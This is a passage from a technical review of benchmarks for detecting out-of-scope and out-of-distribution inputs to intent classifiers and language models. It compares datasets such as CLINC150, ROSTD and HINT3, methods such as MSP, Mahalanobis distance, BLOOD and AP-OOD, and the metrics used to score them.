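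The best recall of any system was 66.0%, and the paper concludes that all the methods struggle with out-of-scope queries. That is true of the decisions the methods made, but recall at one threshold is a poorer measure of how well they ranked the queries. At its threshold, BERT gave the wrong answer to 3.8% of in-scope queries, so it cannot have rejected more than that. For the idealised detector A, catching 52.3% of out-of-scope queries while rejecting at most 3.8% of in-scope ones implies an AUROC of at least 90%. A stricter threshold would have caught more out-of-scope queries. But the researchers chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, and with 3,000 in-scope validation queries to 100 out-of-scope ones, rejecting queries could do little to raise that score. This may be why two weaker classifiers had zero recall on Imbalanced.

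### ROSTD and the effect of the writers

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) released ROSTD, a set of about 4,590 out-of-scope sentences, in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They designed it to accompany an existing set of some 43,000 requests about things like alarms and the weather. The "R" stands for "real", but annotators wrote the sentences. They looked at examples of each supported intent, then wrote sensible, grammatical sentences that matched none of them. Two new annotators checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Of the final sentences, 34% are underspecified questions ("how many jobs is having been lost") and 28% are subjective ones ("What color goes well with navy blue?").

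The same paper also tests its detectors on SNIPS, which has seven intents, by holding out some of them. In the main test, the known intents cover at least 75% of the training queries. The researchers call their threshold measure a false-positive rate, but they treat OOD as the positive class, so the measure is FAR95.

| Score | ROSTD, AUROC / FAR95 (%) | SNIPS, AUROC / FAR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 16.7 |
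| MSP with logits divided by 1,000 | 76.9 / 60.5 | 94.3 / 31.3 |
| Language model likelihood | 95.4 / 18.9 | 81.7 / 54.6 |
| Language model likelihood ratio | 96.4 / 20.1 | 92.7 / 35.2 |
| Generative classifier likelihood | 97.4 / 10.9 | 85.2 / 44.6 |
| Generative classifier likelihood ratio | 98.2 / 7.4 | 94.2 / 22.2 |

Plain likelihood scored 25 AUROC points higher than MSP on ROSTD but 12 points lower on SNIPS, as the theory of semantic and background features predicts. In SNIPS, the out-of-scope queries differ from the in-scope ones only in intent. The ROSTD queries also have new intents, but different people wrote them on unrelated subjects, and a language model can detect the unfamiliar vocabulary. A detector can therefore score well on purpose-written queries partly because different people wrote them.

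MSP's FAR95 of 100% is probably due to tied scores. If the classifier gives more than 5% of OOD sentences a probability that rounds to 1, no threshold can flag 95% of them without rejecting every sentence. Dividing the logits by 1,000 spread out the top probabilities, and FAR95 fell to 60.5%.

The likelihood ratio subtracts the log-probability of a second, "background" language model:

score(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_B(x)

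Model M learns from the training queries and model B from copies with about half the words randomly replaced. Both models learn surface features such as common words, so the subtraction removes much of their influence. B also roughly approximates the missing OOD distribution. The results in the table use random replacements drawn in proportion to the square root of each word's frequency. With two other ways of choosing the replacement words, the language model's AUROC on ROSTD fell from 95.4% to 94.7% and 93.6%. These results are exceptions to Gangal and colleagues' claim that the ratio always beats plain likelihood.

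A generative classifier estimates how probable the words are given each intent, and adding up over the intents gives a likelihood that uses the labels. A much simpler method that also uses the labels did nearly as well on ROSTD. It measures how far an ordinary classifier's probabilities are from each intent's share of the training data, and treats a small distance as a sign that a query is OOD. This method had an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 76.9% when the distance was measured from equal shares. ROSTD's intents differ greatly in size, and using the training shares instead of equal shares made no real difference on SNIPS, where they don't.

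### HINT3 and messages from real customers

Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) took the test queries for *HINT3* from three live chatbots in India's retail and gaming markets, which ran on the platform of their employer, Haptik. They used the first message each customer sent in a 15-day period. Domain experts wrote the training queries after studying past messages, and tried to write like customers.

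| Data set | Business | Intents | Training queries | In-scope / out-of-scope test queries | Out-of-scope share | Annotator agreement | BERT, in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | Mattresses | 21 | 328 | 231 / 166 | 42% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| Curekart | Fitness supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 / 539 | 54% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Powerplay11 | Online games | 59 | 471 | 275 / 708 | 72% | 73.4% | 58.5% |

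The accuracy figures use a low threshold of 0.1, so rejection causes few of the errors. The figures are still far below the 96% that BERT reached on CLINC150. The best system's accuracy across all test queries was in the low 70s, in percent, on each data set. A system that rejected every message would score 72% on Powerplay11.

Some of the hardest queries reflect events that the training data did not cover. "Covid19 how can you deliver" is labeled out of scope, but all four commercial and open-source platforms in the study treated it as a request to check whether the shop delivers to a postcode, and a human might well do the same. Annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of the queries, largely because the intents had unclear boundaries, and domain experts settled those cases.

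Annotators also labeled every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages "out of scope", even if the customer's request was supported. Those messages are a background shift, like the slang message to the bank, and systems score higher for rejecting them. This was perhaps the right policy for chatbots with English training data, but it inflates the out-of-scope share and makes recall harder to interpret.

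Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that the systems had learned patterns of wording instead of meaning. When they removed training queries that meant much the same as others, BERT's accuracy on SOFMattress fell from 73.5% to 57.1%. This also cut the training set from 328 queries to 180, so some of the fall could come from having less data.

Later work improved detection of these queries but did not solve the problem. *Exploring the Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes* (2022) reports equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of out-of-scope queries it accepts equals the share of in-scope queries it rejects. On SOFMattress, this rate was 25.9% for a standard classifier and 18.6% for the best of several versions that represented each intent by a random vector. For detector A, an equal error rate of 25.9%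 corresponds to an AUROC of about 82%.

### Unsupported requests inside a supported domain

A bank's assistant should reject a request for a soup recipe, and also a question about mortgages if the bank doesn't offer them. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested related and unrelated queries like these separately in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*. They read 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found only 4 related to banking and none about credit cards, so these queries mostly test whether a banking assistant rejects unrelated requests.

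To get queries that were in-domain but out of scope, like the mortgage questions, they took the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150 and held out 5 of the 15 intents in each, choosing ones similar to those they kept. In banking, for example, they held out the intent for a bill's due date and kept the one for a bill's balance. They also held out 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77. CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries served as the out-of-domain test in every case. They trained each classifier on 5 or 10 queries per known intent, and it rejected any query whose top probability was below a threshold. RoBERTa performed best overall.

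| Data | Training queries per intent | Same domain, in-scope accuracy / out-of-scope recall | Other domains, in-scope accuracy / out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (CLINC150) | 5 | 83.8% / 78.4% | 83.8% / 97.0% |
| Credit cards (CLINC150) | 5 | 64.5% / 86.8% | 81.2% / 96.7% |
| BANKING77 | 5 | 43.0% / 83.1% | 62.1% / 93.9% |
| Banking (CLINC150) | 10 | 76.6% / 86.4% | 89.2% / 95.6% |
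| Credit cards (CLINC150) | 10 | 81.0% / 83.9% | 87.5% / 94.6% |
| BANKING77 | 10 | 59.7% / 79.1% | 70.3% / 94.0% |

The paper reports no AUROC, FPR95 or FAR95, but the first row is close to a comparison at a fixed threshold because the in-scope accuracy is identical. In that row, RoBERTa accepted 21.6% of the unsupported banking requests and only 3.0% of the requests from other domains. In the other rows, the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each kind of query, and both in-scope accuracy and recall were usually lower for the harder kind. A deployed assistant would have to use a single threshold that compromises between the two kinds.

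More training data did not remove the problem, because RoBERTa trained on the full set became more confident about the unsupported banking requests too. Shared keywords were only part of the cause. When the researchers masked the five words that each confusing pair of intents had most in common, the classifier still mixed up most of the pairs. For example, it classified "my water [mask]" as a request for a bill's balance with 84% confidence. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which looks for unsupported inputs in the internal activations of larger language models, also finds near OOD inputs much harder to detect than far OOD inputs, because different intents share large parts of their activation patterns.

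### Language models that choose from a list of intents

A large language model can classify queries without training on the bank's data if its prompt lists the intents and allows the answer "unknown". *Beyond the Known* tests this approach on CLINC150 and BANKING77 with some intents hidden. When half the intents were known, ChatGPT rejected 37% of unknown queries on CLINC150 and 22% on BANKING77. UniNL, a detector built on a small model trained on the known intents, rejected 80% and 78%.

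ChatGPT's recall depended heavily on the length of the list. In another test, the researchers kept the number of unknown intents at 20 and varied the number of known ones.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, 1 example per intent | ChatGPT, 5 examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 62.4% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
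| 30 | 30.6% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 45.6% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

Some of this decline comes from the task itself, because a longer list of intents is more likely to contain one that resembles the unknown query. UniNL declined too, but ChatGPT declined far more. Extra examples helped ChatGPT tell known intents apart, but with 30 or 40 intents they made it less likely to reject unknown queries. GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance in a test with 20 known intents. It labelled 87.5% of known queries correctly, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but rejected only 49.5% of unknown queries, compared with 48.5% for ChatGPT.

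The researchers put all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt and tested ChatGPT on the data set's own out-of-scope queries. About 8.5% of its answers were neither a listed intent nor "unknown". For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math". The paper counts these answers as failures to follow instructions, although a bank using the model could treat any unlisted label as a rejection.

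In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) gave language models a description of every intent and retrieved training examples similar to each query, and had the models reason before answering. They compared seven models on HINT3's real queries with SetFit, a small classifier they had trained on the intents and on artificial out-of-scope queries.

| Data set | SetFit, F1 / out-of-scope recall | Claude 3 Haiku, F1 / out-of-scope recall | Mistral Large, F1 / out-of-scope recall |
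|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 67.2% / 68.1% | 81.5% / 73.6% | 76.7% / 64.6% |
| Curekart | 70.9% / 59.2% | 77.5% / 71.6% | 77.9% / 77.1% |
| Powerplay11 | 63.9% / 66.5% | 64.6% / 56.1% | 66.8% / 60.2% |

The language models did better overall, but the small classifier rejected more of the out-of-scope queries on Powerplay11, which has the longest list of intents. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each system's settings using the same data on which they report results.

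In a controlled experiment with shopping queries, the language models' AUROC fell as intents became broader or more numerous, and it fell faster than SetFit's. These AUROCs need care. The closed models return only a label, so the researchers scored an accepted query as 1 and a rejected one as 0. With two possible scores, the AUROC formula reduces to

AUROC = ½ · (share of in-scope queries accepted + share of out-of-scope queries rejected)

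It describes a single decision rule, whereas SetFit's AUROC covers every threshold.

The same paper also tests rejecting queries based on the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Mistral 7B first picked the best intent with no option to reject, and the system then compared the query's representation with those of that intent's training examples. Out-of-scope recall on Curekart rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, while in-scope accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.6%. On Powerplay11, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%, which would be a poor trade-off for many businesses. As with Llama 3 8B on BANKING77, the model's representations contained information that its use of the "unknown" option did not reflect.

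Language models are also slow. Claude 3 Haiku took about 1.7 seconds per query, compared with 0.03 seconds for SetFit. Arora, Jain and Merugu therefore sent a query to the language model only when SetFit's predictions varied between repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random. This came within about 2 points of the language model's F1 in roughly half the time, excluding one data set whose test queries came from a different source than its training queries. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) takes a similar approach. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) argues that such routing becomes unstable when the inputs change.

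### Newer models and the tendency to accept

In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 11,913 transcribed utterances from the logs of Midea, a Chinese maker of home appliances. The assistant should have ignored or refused only 595 of them (5%), which included garbled speech, background noise and an order to set the air conditioner to 40°C. An assistant that accepted everything would therefore be 95% accurate. None of the six models that worked from a prompt alone reached 95%, and most scored around 90%.

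The paper presents its optimised prompt as an improvement over a generic one, but its results by type of utterance suggest that the new prompt mainly made GPT-5-Chat more willing to accept. Weighted by the size of each type, they give these approximate totals:

| System | Rejected when it should | Rejected when it should not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, generic prompt | 67% | 19% | 80% |
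| GPT-5-Chat, optimised prompt | 47% | 8% | 90% |
| Midea's own system | 50% | 1% | 97% |

Changing the prompt had much the same effect as lowering a threshold. Midea's system is a small model that the company trained on its own logs and supplied with each household's history. It was clearly better at separating the two groups, though it is less than 2 points more accurate than accepting everything.

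The test differs from CLINC150 in which inputs a model should reject. The model should accept a clear command that Midea's appliances don't support, so the assistant can explain that it can't carry out the command. It should reject background noise, but a transcript of a television can read like an ordinary command, and no model given only the text could tell the difference.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four language models on sorting documents into 16 categories or rejecting them. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37% and 64% of documents that fitted no category, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3% and 20%. The paper warns that a model could score 100% by rejecting everything, since the experiment did not measure how many documents that did fit a category the models would reject. *Skill-Use* (2026) includes 53 tasks in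 which an AI agent should leave a "skill", a packaged set of instructions, unused. The six models tested behaved alike on 44 of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the inappropriate uses on the other nine, so even recent models can be too quick to treat a request as in scope.

### Crowd-written and real queries

Crowdsourcing gives researchers control over the queries. Larson and colleagues could collect the same number for every intent, remove duplicates and discard ambiguous cases. Their 1,000 out-of-scope test queries are enough to estimate recall to within about 3 points, compared with about 7 points for the 166 in SOFMattress. But paid workers have no real request of their own, and they have been told what kind of thing to ask for. Their queries contain less slang, misspelling and mixed language than those of customers.

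Real queries also show how often out-of-scope messages occur, which no crowd task can. The rate ranges from 5% at Midea to 72% at Powerplay11, partly because the two projects define the category differently. At 95% recall, detector A with d = 2 would have a precision of about 12% at Midea's rate and 80% at the average rate in HINT3. The bank would have to count its own out-of-scope messages to know which rate is closer to its own.

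The gap between CLINC150 and HINT3 may not be due only to the difference between crowd-written and real queries. HINT3 also has far less training data, at 8 to 21 queries per intent. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap either, because RoBERTa had an in-scope accuracy of 89% on CLINC150's banking domain with only 10 queries per intent, though it had just 10 intents to choose from. In addition, the same kind of worker wrote CLINC150's training and test queries, whereas experts wrote HINT3's training queries and customers wrote its test queries. A bank that writes its own training examples has the same mismatch between its training queries and those its customers send.

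### Where CLINC150 stands now

Researchers still use CLINC150, but not always for its original purpose. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting texts into groups, keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries as a "none" class and notes that two earlier papers on the same task had dropped them. A CLINC150 score may therefore not measure whether a system rejects out-of-scope queries.

In-scope classification on CLINC150 has been nearly saturated since the data set appeared, when BERT scored 96.9%. Out-of-scope detection with a single supported domain can no longer separate good detectors either, since RoBERTa already caught 95% to 97% of the out-of-scope queries in 2021. With all 150 intents, the low recall figures come from 2019 classifiers and are poor evidence about current models. Testing whether this set-up is also saturated would require a current model's recall on the 1,000 out-of-scope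 queries and its accuracy on the 4,500 in-scope ones. Even a perfect result would leave the bank's mortgage question untested, because few of the 1,000 queries are likely to concern banking.

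## Detecting text that comes from another data set

The queries in CLINC150 and HINT3 nearly all look like messages to an assistant, even the ones it should reject. But customers can also paste in a news article, a product review or part of a contract. To test detectors on text of a completely different kind, researchers train a model on one public data set and run it on others built for unrelated tasks. This takes little work because the texts already exist. However, the data sets usually differ in topic, length, vocabulary and format at once, so researchers can't tell from a high score which difference the detector used.

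### Results from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, the short film reviews, and used MSP to detect text from five other data sets. These contained newsgroup posts, image captions, sentences from a translation task, and the sentence pairs of RTE and SNLI. The table gives averages over the five.

| Classifier | AUROC | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 54.2% | 88.4% |
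| LSTM network on word2vec word vectors | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe word vectors | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Large | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 88.7% | 43.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on large amounts of general text, did far better than the older models. The amount of text cannot fully explain this, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens and GloVe on about 840 billion. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. This is probably because the posts are longer and so contain more words that happen to count as praise or complaint.

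BERT Large and RoBERTa have nearly the same AUROC, but their FAR95 differs by 12.5 points. Most of that difference comes from the captions and the translation sentences, where RoBERTa must have assigned high confidence to a minority of the texts.

A year later, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa classifier on each of four data sets (SST-2, the longer IMDB reviews, newsgroup posts and a set of questions) and tested it on texts from other tasks. They also reported a "FAR95", but defined it as the share of OOD inputs accepted, which this report calls FPR95. For MSP with RoBERTa trained on SST-2, the two studies have almost the same AUROC on overlapping OOD data, 88.7% and 88.9%, but their "FAR95" figures, 43.0% and 61.3%, are not comparable because the definitions differ.

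Zhou and colleagues also changed how the classifier learns. They added a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls together the embeddings of examples from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. For each example i with embedding hᵢ, the penalty is, up to a constant,

mean over same-class examples p of ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² + mean over other-class examples n of max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²)

where the margin ξ is the largest squared distance between two same-class examples in the current batch. Compact classes leave more empty space for OOD inputs to fall into.

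| Detector (averages over the four ID data sets) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1% | 35.0% |
| Energy | 94.0% | 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.5% | 7.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance with the contrastive loss | 99.5% | 1.7% |

Switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis distance accounts for most of the improvement and requires no change to training. Training with a more common contrastive loss, which compares only the directions of embeddings, made detection with the Mahalanobis distance slightly worse, with an FPR95 of 10.5%.

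### The near-perfect claim

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, went further and left out the training on ID data. They used a RoBERTa model as released to compute embeddings for the ID texts, then measured how far each new text's embedding was from them. The next table compares this untuned model with one they fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier, using the Mahalanobis distance for both.

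| ID data | OOD data | Fine-tuned, AUROC / FPR95 | Untuned, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | SST-2 | 98.1% / 8.7% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| Newsgroups | RTE | 94.5% / 28.5% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| Newsgroups | IMDB | 96.1% / 20.6% | 99.0% / 1.2% |
| Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 96.4% / 18.9% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 89.3% / 61.8% | 99.6% / 0.4% |
| News, some categories | News, other categories | 87.7% / 46.7% | 55.0% / 93.9% |

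Three more newsgroup pairs also had an FPR95 of 0.0% with the untuned model. The exception is the last row, where the OOD and ID texts come from the same news collection. On that pair, the untuned model was barely better than guessing with the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour distance did better, with an AUROC of 81.6%, but fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 92.5%.

The geometry of the embeddings explains both results. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with an average angle of only 1.5 degrees between the means of two topics, and text from another data set falls well outside it. Fine-tuning spreads the topics until that angle is about 91 degrees, and OOD texts can then fall into the gaps between them. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect on hidden news categories, which start inside the same cluster as the known categories and separate from them only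 after fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues call their method "zero-shot" because it does not update the model on any data. It still requires stored ID texts, and the Mahalanobis distance also requires their labels. The untuned model cannot do the classification itself. Its accuracy on the 20 newsgroup topics was 5.3%, about the rate expected from guessing. Training only the final layer on top of it raised accuracy to at most 61%, compared with 86% for training the whole network. A bank could run a frozen copy of the model as the detector alongside its fine-tuned intent classifier, but it would have to process each message twice. It could instead stop fine-tuning early. With one training method, the AUROC for newsgroups against RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

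These models are all small and old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, although *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports a similar gap for the larger LLaMA models.

### BLOOD and the two kinds of shift

Distance scores need the training data, which companies often keep private. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed a score, BLOOD, that needs only the model's weights. A network transforms a text's representation layer by layer, and BLOOD measures how much the next layer's output would change if the current representation h changed slightly:

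φ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂hⱼ)²

Here fᵢ is the i-th output of the next layer. A large φ means an abrupt transformation and suggests that the input is OOD. Computing every derivative would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors. Jelenić and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly smooths the transformations of ID texts and often leaves those of other texts as abrupt as before.

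The comparison of the scores used one pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data sets for each kind of shift. For semantic shift, it held out half the newsgroup topics. For background shift, it used SST-2 as in-distribution data and Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution data. The figures are AUROCs. ELECTRA is another small model, from 2020.

| Model | Shift | BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
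|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Semantic | 61.6% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa | Background | 62.7% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| ELECTRA | Semantic | 62.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| ELECTRA | Background | 59.4% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

BLOOD beat every other method in the comparison on background shift but lagged on semantic shift. The researchers suggest that it responds to how the network encodes a text, while most of the other scores respond to the network's output, which a new class is more likely to affect. They also suspect that Yelp's longer reviews contain more clues to the reviewer's sentiment, which would make the classifier more confident on OOD data.

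BLOOD's lead on background shift is not very impressive. For the idealised detector A, an AUROC of 62.7% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 88%. The comparison also left out perplexity, which Arora and colleagues had used to reach 98.7% on the same pair of data sets. Perplexity requires a second model tuned on ID text, so BLOOD remains useful when the training data are unavailable.

On far OOD text, BLOOD usually did better than other scores that don't need training data, but the Mahalanobis distance beat it in 15 of 16 tests. The results also depended on the ID task. With RoBERTa trained to classify patents, BLOOD had an AUROC of 89.5% and MSP 70.2%. With only two of the patent classes, BLOOD fell to 79.7% and MSP rose to 89.7%. The classifier had fewer classes to confuse, so it was probably unsure about fewer of the ID texts, which made low confidence a better sign of OOD text.

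### AP-OOD and models that generate text

A model that writes summaries or translations has no class probabilities, so MSP doesn't apply. The usual substitute averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average ID text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging can erase the difference between ID and OOD texts. In their toy example, each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), so both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

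AP-OOD learns a set of directions w and gives more weight to the tokens that point along each one:

pooled value = Σₛ aₛ · (wᵀzₛ), with aₛ proportional to exp(β · wᵀzₛ)

where zₛ is the embedding of token s and the weights aₛ add up to 1. The detector computes the same value for the ID texts as a whole and adds up the squared differences over all directions. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the pooled value is about 1.93 for the ID texts in the toy example and 0 for the OOD texts, so a single direction separates them. With β = 0, every token has equal weight and the method can do no more than the Mahalanobis distance.

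On real text, AP-OOD had a much lower FPR95 than the Mahalanobis distance with averaged tokens. Hofmann and colleagues tested both on an existing model trained to summarise BBC news. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 2.4% on Reddit posts and 92.2% on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, while AP-OOD had 0.0% and 12.9%. News from a different publisher is the harder test and the more realistic one for a news summariser. Translation was harder still, with an average FPR95 of 75.3% for AP-OOD on the input texts.

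The perplexity of the model's own summaries was worse than chance at detecting CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, with an AUROC of 41.7%. Earlier researchers had noticed that such a model often summarizes CNN articles with the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted". If the model gives sentences like this a high probability, these failed summaries will have low perplexity, and the articles will look as if they came from the training data.

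Current chatbots use a decoder-only design, in which one network reads the prompt and continues it. Hofmann and colleagues tested this design with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Its training data, the Pile, is a very broad collection of text and served as the ID data.

| OOD text | Perplexity, AUROC / FPR95 | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC / FPR95 | AP-OOD, AUROC / FPR95 |
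|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 65.1% / 72.7% | 35.3% / 92.9% | 88.0% / 88.3% |
| Companies' annual reports | 48.3% / 86.9% | 54.7% / 87.8% | 68.1% / 91.5% |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5% / 68.6% | 75.5% / 98.1% | 91.8% / 40.3% |
| Clinical records | 85.9% / 65.2% | 75.7% / 90.8% | 86.4% / 57.4% |
| Tweets | 99.2% / 2.9% | 97.9% / 10.9% | 99.1% / 1.5% |

On 4chan posts, AP-OOD has a much higher AUROC than perplexity but a worse FPR95. The paper describes a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD texts accepted, and the naming convention doesn't explain the discrepancy. At that threshold, perplexity detects 27% of the 4chan posts and AP-OOD only 12%, so the two ROC curves must cross. A likely reason is that AP-OOD scores a small share of the Pile as stranger than most 4chan posts. If that share is about 12%, a threshold that accepts 95% of the Pile would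 also accept most of the posts, while one that accepts 85% would reject most of them. With perplexity, roughly a quarter of the posts are extremely improbable and the rest look fairly ordinary. Perplexity is therefore the better choice here when only 5% of ordinary text can be rejected, although the paper reports no measure of spread for this experiment.

The Mahalanobis distance averages only 67.8% in this test, although it was near perfect on the newsgroup pairs without fine-tuning. The two tests use different models and compute embeddings differently, but the main reason for the drop is probably the breadth of the ID data, since the Pile cannot form one tight cluster as the newsgroup posts do. Hofmann and colleagues add that, for large language models, companies keep the training data secret, text clearly outside such broad data is hard to find, and several phases of training make it unclear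 which data count as ID. Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how well the scores would work on a current model.

### Surface cues

Critics object that such pairs are easy because the texts look different. Word counts alone nearly separated all of Arora and colleagues' background pairs, and length alone would have nearly separated IMDB from SST-2. Inputs from RTE and MNLI are also recognizable by their format, because each is two sentences joined together.

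The results from Uppaal and colleagues for untuned RoBERTa can be used to roughly test the objection, because the pairs they compare differ in the source of the text, the classes, or both. The scores are AUROCs computed with the Mahalanobis distance.

| | Same classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | No shift | 55.0% (hidden news categories) |
| Different source | 99.6% (IMDB and SST-2) | 99.0% to 100.0% (newsgroups and seven other data sets) |

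This score detected text from a new source almost perfectly, even when the subject and the labels stayed the same, but it barely detected new classes from the same source. Fine-tuned models also show this gap, but it is smaller. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class at random, none of their methods reached an AUROC of 80%, although the same methods had scored up to 99.3% and 98.9% on those two data sets against text from other tasks. The contrastive loss had helped a lot in the earlier tests, but here it improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by little more than 1 point.

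The objection about surface cues is well supported, but not proven for every pair of data sets. A hidden class resembles the known classes in both meaning and style, so comparisons that use one remove both kinds of cue at once. Researchers could separate the two by cutting all texts to the same length, giving them the same format, and reporting the AUROC of length alone. Surface cues also do not help every detector. The word-count classifier of 2020 used only vocabulary, and its confidence was still close to useless for detecting text from another data set.

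People usually defend far OOD tests by saying that such inputs do occur. Hofmann and colleagues cite a recipe sent to a news summariser, and HINT3 includes customer messages in languages that the chatbots didn't support. A detector that rejects these inputs because of their format is right to do so. This defence is fair, but a length limit or a language check might catch many of the same inputs, and a benchmark ought to report how well such simple rules do.

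Detectors that are sensitive to format can also reject text that a classifier would handle well. A RoBERTa classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDB film reviews correctly labeled 91.0% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 94.3% of IMDB ones. The untuned detector with a near-perfect FPR95 of 0.4% would reject almost all of the SST-2 reviews, including thousands that the classifier could have labeled correctly.

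### Reading a score near 100%

A score of 100% is strong evidence that a detector works on the data sets in the test. If it accepts none of 3,000 RTE texts, its true acceptance rate for similar texts is very probably below 0.1%. But the bank would learn nothing about contracts or mortgage questions by testing more RTE texts. The sample size for predicting performance on new kinds of text is the number of data sets, which is seven in the newsgroup experiments. Hofmann and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work, since most OOD inputs that a system might receive remain untested.

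Even with an FPR95 of 0%, most rejections can be mistaken when OOD inputs are rare, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of ID inputs. If 1% of the bank's messages are OOD, only about 17% of rejections are correct. An AUROC of 100% implies that a looser threshold would avoid nearly all of the mistaken rejections. But how far the bank can safely loosen the threshold depends on the OOD messages closest to its own data, and a test on film reviews and image captions contains none of those.

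## Accuracy suites that test a trained model on other domains

A detector that rejects all unfamiliar text also rejects text that the system could have handled. Accuracy suites use labelled test sets from several domains to test whether a classifier can handle text from a new domain, an ability called OOD generalisation.

Suppose the bank trains its intent classifier on chat messages and then starts to receive emails. The intents stay the same, but emails are longer and more formal. To find out how well the classifier copes, the bank could label some emails and run the classifier on them without further training. Researchers do the same with public data. They train a model on one data set, test it on held-out examples from that data set, and then test it on other data sets with the same labels. They report the difference as a drop:

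absolute drop = A_ID − A_OOD

relative drop = (A_ID − A_OOD) / A_ID

If the classifier correctly labels 90% of chat messages and 72% of emails, the absolute drop in accuracy is 18 percentage points and the relative drop is 20%.

A drop has two possible causes. The model may have learned the wrong things for the new domain, or the new test set may simply be harder. Let A(S→T) be the accuracy of a model trained on data set S and tested on data set T. Then

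A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the accuracy lost by training on another domain. If a classifier trained on emails got only 80% of emails right, because customers describe several problems in one email, then 10 of the 18 points would be due to difficulty and 8 to the shift. GLUE-X and BOSS, the two best-known suites for text, give only the total in their headline results.

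### GLUE-X

GLUE is a set of English language-understanding tasks, and by 2023 more than 20 models had outscored people on it. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds test sets from other domains. The scores below are for people and for ELECTRA-large, the best of the models fine-tuned in the paper.

| Training data | Task | OOD test data | ELECTRA-large | People |
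|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | Inference | MNLI's other genres, SNLI, SICK | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | NewsQA | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| RTE | Inference | SciTail, HANS | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | QQP, Twitter | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | MRPC, Twitter | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | SICK | 81.1 | 80.3 |
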